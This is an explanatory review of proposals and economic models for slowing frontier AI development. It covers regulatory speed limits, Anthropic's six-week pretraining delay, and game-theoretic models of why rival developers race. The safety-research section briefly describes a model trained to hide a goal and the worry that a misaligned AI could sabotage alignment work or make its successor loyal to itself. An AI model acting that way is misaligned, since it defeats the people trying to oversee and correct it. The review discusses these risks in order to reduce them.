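China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. Its members agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI automates coding, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to begin it now.

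In August the group considered the risk limit the best option if done well, but by November one of its writers, Westover, was arguing against relying on it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) doubts that anyone knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on their own judgment while companies pressed them to approve, so companies might carry on as before, but with official approval. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to braking only near the edge of a cliff. He would restrict AI research immediately, for example by barring the use of models less than six months old. By contrast, IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research and shifting resources only after companies cross them. This avoids needless delay if the thresholds are right and companies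 can stop in time.

Limits on computing power are easier to check than estimates of risk, but they may not gain much time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on capability research from January 2027. They estimate that this would delay an explosion in AI abilities by about a year, which they call "most likely insufficient" to prevent a takeover. They would use the year to prepare a more durable policy.

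### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan asks whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay. In his three-way split of computing power, the share for safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which protects every later model:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*).

The brackets contain the two hazards AI would pose without any safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the total.

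The regulator in Gan's scenario promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed 4.9%, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the developer. Without regulation, the developer would exceed that hazard limit after about 13 months, and three quarters of the danger would fall in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff.

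The minimum time for safety work follows in five steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, enough for a 94% chance of catastrophe within one month. This is 57 times the limit.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. At the usual 5% share of computing power, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard. Using all the computing power makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
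4. The 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months, before rounding.
5. The developer has 30 months, made up of the 18-month takeoff and the 12 months of permitted delay.

The work fits into the available time, but it would not if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and no rule could then fulfill both promises. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

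Gan therefore tests a plan that does leave some. For the first 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research and does not make its models more capable. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original 18-month path, with every advance coming a year later, using 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Result |
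|---|---|
| Below 57% | No rule can keep both promises |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown |
| 69% | A year of safety work first keeps both promises, with an 8% risk of catastrophe and a loss of 13% of five-year services |
| 100% | 7.5 months of safety work first is enough, with an 8% risk and a loss of 4.1% of five-year services |

The 8% risk compares with 75% at full speed. If research proved as productive as Gan assumes, the longer plan would leave a risk of 2%. The loss of services looks small because customers would gain far more in the later years, when AI is more capable and more plentiful. Under the longer plan, they would receive no services for the first 30 months.

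A serious problem for Gan's result is its assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the rule. A company with no customers for two and a half years would need investors or a government to pay for the new chips. Without that money, it could not catch up using only a small share of its computing power, and it could not do as much safety work. The cheaper plan has a milder version of the same problem.

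The fall from 75% to 8% is also not independent evidence that safety research works, because Gan chose the research's productivity to match the AI Futures Project's figure of 40%. He treated the group's risk limit as a year-long pause at the start and calculated how productive research must be for that pause to cut the risk that far. He also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects later ones just as well. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the plan would need more productive research than he assumes.

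### How a pause can backfire

If safety research achieves nothing, a slower takeoff only gives dangerous models more time to do harm. In that case, Gan finds that reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Restricting AI research to older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the models in use are most dangerous.

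In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. The developer's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. Waiting adds 0.028 to the total hazard, and faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. A pause that starts after about month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model in use during the pause is already too dangerous.

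This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow, a rush after the pause could add more risk than the pause removed. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement could lead to such a rush, because unused chips could pile up while the agreement lasted and cause a very fast takeoff if it collapsed.

The best time to pause also depends on what researchers can learn from stronger models. In Gan's main case, an immediate year-long pause with safety work cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge becomes useless, the best start is about nine months in, which leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once. Pausing at all matters much more here than choosing the best month. A late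 pause works best in Bostrom's multiphase model because he assumes a larger burst of learning from the most capable system.

A late pause is also harder to enforce. *AI breakout time*, a forum post on enforcing a pause, points out that AI helps researchers build the next AI, so the last steps to a dangerous system take less time than the earlier ones. A pause 80% of the way to such a system would leave governments less time to catch a cheater than a pause at 60%.

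Wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would end the investment boom that drives AI progress and bring on a long "AI winter". Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely, because people will not forget a technology that promises so much. She considers stopping too little a far worse mistake than stopping too much. A complete halt would threaten the investment boom more than a rule that reserves most computing power for paying customers.

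Nobody knows in advance how dangerous AI will be, so regulators might adjust the permitted speed of development as evidence comes in. In a 2026 paper that Gan summarizes, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that such an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

### How much a month of safety research achieves

Published figures for how much safety research reduces risk differ enormously. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that if someone had built superintelligence in 2022, the chance of catastrophe would have been 50%, and that each year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. At that rate, the first year would remove about 2% of the risk, and solving the problem would take about 50 years. In Gan's scenario, a year of research at the usual share of computing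 power removes about 64% of later hazard. The two calculations measure risk slightly differently, but that explains little of the gap.

McAleese expected the field to grow and its work to become more relevant as researchers got closer to the systems they were worried about, but he also expected easy discoveries to run out. His guess predates models that act as capable agents, so it may be too low for today. The higher figure is also uncertain, because Gan derived it from another group's guess. Whether a regulator should plan a pause of months or decades depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

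AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. In an early test, published in July 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked AI agents to discover it. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The test was also easier to grade than most alignment research, because the researchers already knew the answer.

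AI agents can run many experiments at once, but this helps less when people cannot easily check the results, such as when they cannot tell a good alignment method from a convincing bad one. A misaligned AI might also sabotage the work or make the next model loyal to itself. The AI Futures Project proposes limiting companies to older models for AI research, partly to delay that danger. But the limits could keep safety researchers from using the best models, unless regulators exempted them.

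### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, or learned parameters, from theft. No safety incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

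Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research and can develop better methods while it waits.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if the company keeps it up throughout the takeoff. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Häggström considers the 14-day wait far from adequate and compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

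*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, besides the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. If they find a better way to align the next model, the gain could be far greater than that from a few extra days. Nobody has estimated that gain, so the announcement shows that a leading company can accept some delay, but not yet how much safer the delay makes anyone.

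### Defensive technology first

Developers can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom called this differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. McAleese recommends it because it can lower other existential risks as well as the risk from AI.

Suppose an AI that can design viruses is due in one year, and a reliable system for detecting and stopping new diseases is due in two. Without the detection system, the AI brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, or about 11% over the year between them. If developers reverse the order, they avoid nearly all of that risk and still have both technologies after two years, but they give up one year of the AI's benefits, such as new medicines.

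In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. IFP applies a similar idea to AI companies, which would move people and computing power into useful applications, safer models or measures that help society withstand harm once automated AI research became too risky.

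Many technologies, such as AI that finds software flaws, serve both attack and defense, so who gets access first can matter more than what is invented first. Giving defenders the system first helps if they can fix the flaws before attackers get something similar. A software company may issue a fix in days, but hospitals and power stations can take much longer to install it. A lead of a few weeks may be enough to protect a website but too short to help against a pandemic, because vaccines need trials and factories.

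### Benefits from narrower AI

Some researchers would delay building the most dangerous kind of AI and use safer kinds in the meantime. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and the ability to act independently. He would prevent companies from building systems that are strong in all three, and encourage "tool AI" that people can control. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable, but it only predicts the shapes of proteins and takes no actions of its own.

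Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have wide knowledge but no goals in the world. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are. Scientists could ask it which experiment would be most informative. It could also check an AI agent's planned actions, estimating the chance that each would do harm and blocking any whose chance was too high.

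The main objection is that the largest benefits need general systems that can act. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, but making a medicine also involves choosing what to treat, testing for side effects and running trials. Amodei's hope of curing most diseases within a decade rests on AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing and running experiments. A Scientist AI could suggest the experiments, but people would still have to carry them out. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a computer carry out its answers.

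How much this objection matters depends on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose general AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and narrower AI a 5% chance. If a catastrophe has zero value, as in the simplest expected-value formula, choosing narrower AI forever makes sense only if it gives up at most 16% of the benefits. If 60% of the benefits require general AI, a permanent restriction would make sense only if the risk from general AI were above 60%, even if narrower AI were perfectly safe.

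A temporary restriction does much less harm, because people go without those benefits only while it lasts. Narrower AI could also provide some of them during the delay. If it produced treatments that slowed aging, a longer delay would be acceptable even on a person-affecting view.

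## Why competing developers put speed before safety

Slowing development improves safety most when all the leading developers slow down together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*, an economic model of companies deciding when to stop developing a dangerous technology.

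The main reason to doubt that rival developers can cooperate is that they may keep racing even if they all understand the danger, fear it and would like to slow down. A developer that speeds up keeps the extra customers, profit or power, while the extra danger falls on everyone, including its rivals.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Economists study this problem as a game, in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

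Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If both are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and each company gets half the market if none occurs, so each has an expected value of 45 (0.9 × 50). Each company that hurries adds 15 percentage points to that chance, but a company that hurries alone takes 80% of the market if there is no catastrophe.

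| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 15, B gets 60 |
| A hurries | A gets 60, B gets 15 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Each developer gains 15 by hurrying, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to hurry, which gives each of them 30 instead of the 45 they would each get if neither hurried. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, although both would be better off if neither confessed.

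When A hurries alone, A gains 15 and B loses 30, so the companies' combined expected value falls from 90 to 75. A has no selfish reason to count B's loss. The table also leaves out everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. A promise to be careful doesn't help by itself, because A gains by breaking it whether or not B keeps it.

Governments may also put speed before safety. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful".

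However, the dilemma depends on how much hurrying raises the risk. If a company hurrying alone raised the risk to 45% instead of 25%, it could expect only 44 (0.55 × 80), and would do better to stay careful as long as its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that when the danger is high compared with the profit from further progress, a company prefers to stop if its rival stops.

### Racing to the precipice

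*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

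A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the extra danger from its own AI matters only if the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

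*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five is less likely to win, so its own precautions are less likely to matter, but it gains just as much speed by dropping them.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three levels of knowledge, always with *µ* = 2.

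| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' skill raises the risk of disaster because teams learn when they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak will cut precautions because it can't win otherwise. If everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level is limited to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

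However, additional teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams cut precautions in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With *µ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, knowledge can also reduce competition if states discover a wide gap between their capabilities, but a narrow gap gives them reason to cut precautions.

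The most reckless competitor may be the one slightly behind the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. A hostile state that is close behind may gamble on using it now because it could win that way, while a state that is far behind has little to gain from the gamble. In the first case, the danger to both states falls if the trailing state catches up.

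All these models assume that safety slows a developer down, so they apply less well to precautions that customers will pay for.

### More companies and fewer precautions

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, attribute the conflict between speed and safety to limited resources, which each company divides between the two. Putting more into speed improves a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting more into safety lowers the chance that this AI causes a catastrophe, but delays its arrival.

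When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed rather than safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This is probably because, as with the five teams, a company's safety spending protects the world only if that company builds AGI first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the company that succeeds. Above that size, companies keep racing even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they had taken part in the race, so they "may as well participate".

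Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every company 100. At a 60% risk of catastrophe, reaching AGI has an expected value of −20 (40 − 60). A company that stays out while four others race expects −60. If it joins, has a one-in-five chance of winning and does not change the risk, it expects −52. It therefore joins, although every company would be better off if nobody built AGI. The critical point in this example is a 50% risk, where the expected value of reaching AGI is zero. A market reaches that point when enough companies have entered to raise the risk to 50%.

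Giving companies more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on risk also changes at the critical size. Extra resources raise the risk in a more crowded market, but in a market with few companies they can lower it, because some of them go into safety. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a field with only two or three developers.

The model may help explain why AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every company relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies can want such a rule for selfish reasons.

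Developers benefit from being first, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), because early users supply data that improves the product, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it costly to switch. But competition can also delay releases. If two companies' systems are likely to have the same flaws, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether both systems are safe. Choi and colleagues find that this can lead to too little experimentation when tests before release are unreliable. They assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after one accident, so the result applies better to faulty products than to a loss of control.

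### Three companies in Gan's contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each cause of racing contributes. In the paper's model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each devotes another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future profits of all three.

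If the companies survive, they split half of the industry's value equally and compete for the other half as a prize. Each month of lead raises a company's odds against a rival by about 8%. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

Gan then calculates how much one more month of delay must improve safety for the companies to accept it. If all three wait together, none falls behind the others. The month costs them 0.25% of the value of their future profits, because those profits arrive later. They accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by at least 0.25 percentage points.

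A company that waits alone also loses about 2.5% of its expected profits because its chance of winning the prize falls, which brings its total loss to 2.75%. It removes only a third as much hazard as all three companies would by waiting together, since the other two don't slow down. For a company to accept waiting alone, a month's delay by all three would therefore have to reduce the hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. That is 33 times the reduction needed to justify a joint delay.

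The table shows what follows for the takeoff from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| There is no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
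| One rule sets the same research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the prize first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule. If each company must first count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then cuts it by only 27 points more. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other because a company that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed.

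In Gan's model, adding competitors raises the risk. With two companies, each would spend 11% of its computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 53%. With four, each would spend 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%. These figures assume that adding a company does not by itself add danger. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

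Better safety research doesn't remove the pressure either. If it became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but the companies would speed up, so the actual risk would be 66%. Stafford and colleagues call this response risk compensation, and find that it can outweigh the safety improvement. Even if every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing would leave a risk of 54%, so Gan does not expect the audits in the September 2026 White House accord to slow the race.

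### Restraint by one company, and shared findings

If one of the three companies adopts the slow pace of the common rule on its own, the other two cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, because their slow rival has little chance of catching them. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only about a quarter of the improvement the common rule would bring.

Most of that improvement comes from removing the careful company's own share of the risk. If the other two did not react, the risk would still fall to about 61%. They have no reason to slow much further, because they are still competing with each other. The careful company's chance of winning drops from 33% to about 1%.

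Short delays hurt a company's chances much less. Falling six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals, the length of Anthropic's announced delay, would lower its chance of winning the prize only from 33% to 31%. Even in this model, a developer can therefore show some restraint without losing much, but not enough restraint to replace a common rule.

Full sharing of findings would slow the race as much as the common rule would. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, nobody could get ahead, and research would no longer improve a company's chance of winning the prize. Each company's work would also speed up all three companies, and it would bring that company's own profits forward only a third as much as before while adding the same danger. The company would then weigh the benefits and dangers of its research in the same proportion as the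 whole industry.

This is consistent with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge can make a race more dangerous, because the teams in that paper learn how far ahead their rivals are but not how to catch up.

In practice, companies could publish late or keep their best research secret, and either would restore a reason to race. Each company has a motive to collect everyone else's discoveries while hiding its own. Foreign competitors could also use the published findings. The model covers the danger of AI escaping control, so it leaves out the help that publication might give to criminals and terrorists.

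### How far to trust the 69 months

Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75% risk, taking both from the AI Futures Project's example. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses a strength of competition that produces this result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for companies to race this fast, given his other assumptions, but it can't prove that competition makes them do so.

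At a full-speed risk of 25%, the common rule would lead to a takeoff of about 48 months instead of 69 and lower the risk to about 4%. The contest would then explain 44% of the gap on average, less than the failure to count the danger to others. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, companies would use more than half their computing power for capability research even without a prize for being early. AI researchers' median estimates are lower, at 5% to 10%, but they are not for a full-speed takeoff. If safety research achieved nothing, even companies acting together would not slow down.

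As in Gan's model of a single developer, computing power doubles every six months regardless of the rule. After 69 months the companies would have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, although they would have used less than a thousandth of it for capability research. The 69-month length maximizes the companies' joint profits. It is not a recommendation for society, because it leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what other people lose in a catastrophe.

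The comparison between acting alone and acting together is more reliable than any of these numbers. If one company holds back alone, the danger from its rivals remains and they become more likely to win, whether the full-speed risk is 25% or 75%.

### The suicide region

If part of the danger restrains each company, a large enough catastrophe might be expected to stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and the loser gets almost nothing. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deployment, *p* the chance of catastrophe and *D* the damage it would do to each player. The results are

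deploying first: (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy first: −*p* × *D*.

The expected damage, *p* × *D*, appears in both lines, so deploying first is better whenever (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than *I*, however large the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a player deploys even though it expects a loss.

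With a prize of 100, a deployment cost of 10 and a 50% chance of catastrophe, the results are as follows.

| Outcome for one player | Catastrophe costs it 200 | Catastrophe costs it 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −60 | −960 |
| Its rival deploys first | −100 | −1,000 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, a player is 40 better off deploying first than letting the rival do so. The suicide region, meaning the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss, runs from 20 to 220 in the first column. In the second column, the worse catastrophe extends it to 2,020.

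A developer that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it expects that winning the race would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, winning is worth an extra 20 when a catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, and an extra 200 when it counts as a loss of 2,000. The developers most afraid of catastrophe may therefore race hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, though rivals who each believe their own AI would be safer cannot all be right.

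The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, just as soon and with the same risk. The model therefore compares only the first two rows of the table. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes both sides more cautious.

Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability *q* if the first player waits. Waiting then has an expected value of −*q* × *p* × *D*, and deploying first is better only if

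(1 − *p*) × *V* − *I* > (1 − *q*) × *p* × *D*.

This condition depends on the damage unless *q* is exactly 1. If a catastrophe costs 200, the player should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do so. If it costs 2,000, that threshold rises to 96%, so even a 5% chance that the rival will hold back makes waiting the better choice.

Waiting can also be worthwhile when the rival is certain to deploy, as long as the rival then deploys later and more safely. If the extra time lowered the risk from 50% to 45%, waiting would give −900 in the second column instead of −960. Tan assumes that safety improves with time but leaves out this benefit by comparing the players' results at a single moment.

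The assumption that a rival will go ahead if one developer waits is most plausible in a crowded field, where some company probably will. It is weaker when two companies are far ahead of everyone else, because if either waits, only one close competitor remains.

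## When rivals can hold back together

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer races whether or not it expects its rival to hold back. In an assurance game, it does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. Economists also call this game a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either could catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both equilibria. Both hunters prefer the stag, but each will hunt it only if they trust the other to join in.

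### The risk that changes the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race to superintelligence becomes an assurance game once the players think the risk is high enough. Two players each choose to build or to pause. If neither builds, nothing changes and each scores 0. A player gains *W* by winning the race safely and loses *W* if a rival builds safe superintelligence first. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability *p*, each player loses *D* in the catastrophe. The table shows one player's results when *W* is 10 and *D* is 90.

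| Outcome for one player | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| It pauses and its rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At a risk of 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building is still better against a rival that builds (−18 instead of −26), but pausing is better against a rival that pauses. The game changes when building alone stops being worthwhile, at

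*p* = *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Here that is 10%. It would be 1% if a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it were only as bad as winning is good. The post points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

The post partly replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because countries can build them without using them. With superintelligence, he says, building it and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that waited could not retaliate. Ash concludes that a treaty could hold only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". But the formula does not include the cost of losing, so fear of a rival's victory cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

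Fear of losing still matters because it raises how confident each side must be that the other will pause. At a risk of 20%, a player with the results in the table should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If the loss from losing the race were 40 instead of 10, it would need to be 67% sure. At a risk of 12%, which is barely inside the assurance game, it would need to be 81% sure even if the loss were still 10. Two countries could therefore both want an agreement, have no reason to cheat on it, and still fail to reach one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma for this reason.

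The values of *W* and *D* are also disputable. One commenter notes that a leader who expects superintelligence to keep them from dying of old age may value winning about as much as they fear catastrophe, which would put the threshold near 50%. On the other hand, the post assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. If the loser's AI could also escape control, a second builder would add to the danger, and if the risk were high, a country would do better to pause even while its rival raced.

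### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two countries that each choose to race or to pause. In their model, the country that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused. Racing also improves a country's chance of winning, from 50% to 82% if the two are evenly matched and the other pauses.

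The result depends mainly on the harm from a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. The table applies the paper's formulas to evenly matched countries.

| Assumptions | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| The same, but racing raises the chance of winning only to 68% | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
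| The loser keeps 30% of the value of winning | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

The middle column is the assurance game. In the last column, a catastrophe would be so harmful that each country pauses even if the other races. Cooperation becomes easier when extra speed is less likely to decide the race and when losing is less disastrous.

In an uneven race, the leader can pause while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries choose the same policy, and the winner takes everything. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If a catastrophe is worse than that, the laggard pauses too.

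A pause in this model is less strict than the moratorium in the paper's title. Two countries that pause still develop superintelligence, slowly and without risk, and one of them eventually wins. Under a lasting ban, neither would get superintelligence. If a country that broke the ban were sure to come first, breaking it would be in that country's interest until a catastrophe was about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good (0.85 / 0.15), compared with 1.6 times for breaking a pause. Self-interested countries would therefore accept slow and careful development more readily than they would give superintelligence up.

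Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are getting closer to being met because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite opinion polls, open letters, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But the order is poor evidence of a trend. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that President Trump rescinded it as one of his first acts in office and that his administration titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". A summary of the research from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, *The Selfish Moratorium*, is more cautious and treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question.

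### Two companies and a rising safety threshold

Real developers can change speed as they go and respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can choose any speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below full speed and sets a threshold. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both companies face a shared risk of a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits, and this risk may grow as the leading company moves further past the threshold. Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means advancing together with the threshold.

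A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Suppose development at full speed raises a company's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, so both gain 10% a year when both race. Suppose also that safety advances at half the full speed of development and that the hazard above the threshold is constant.

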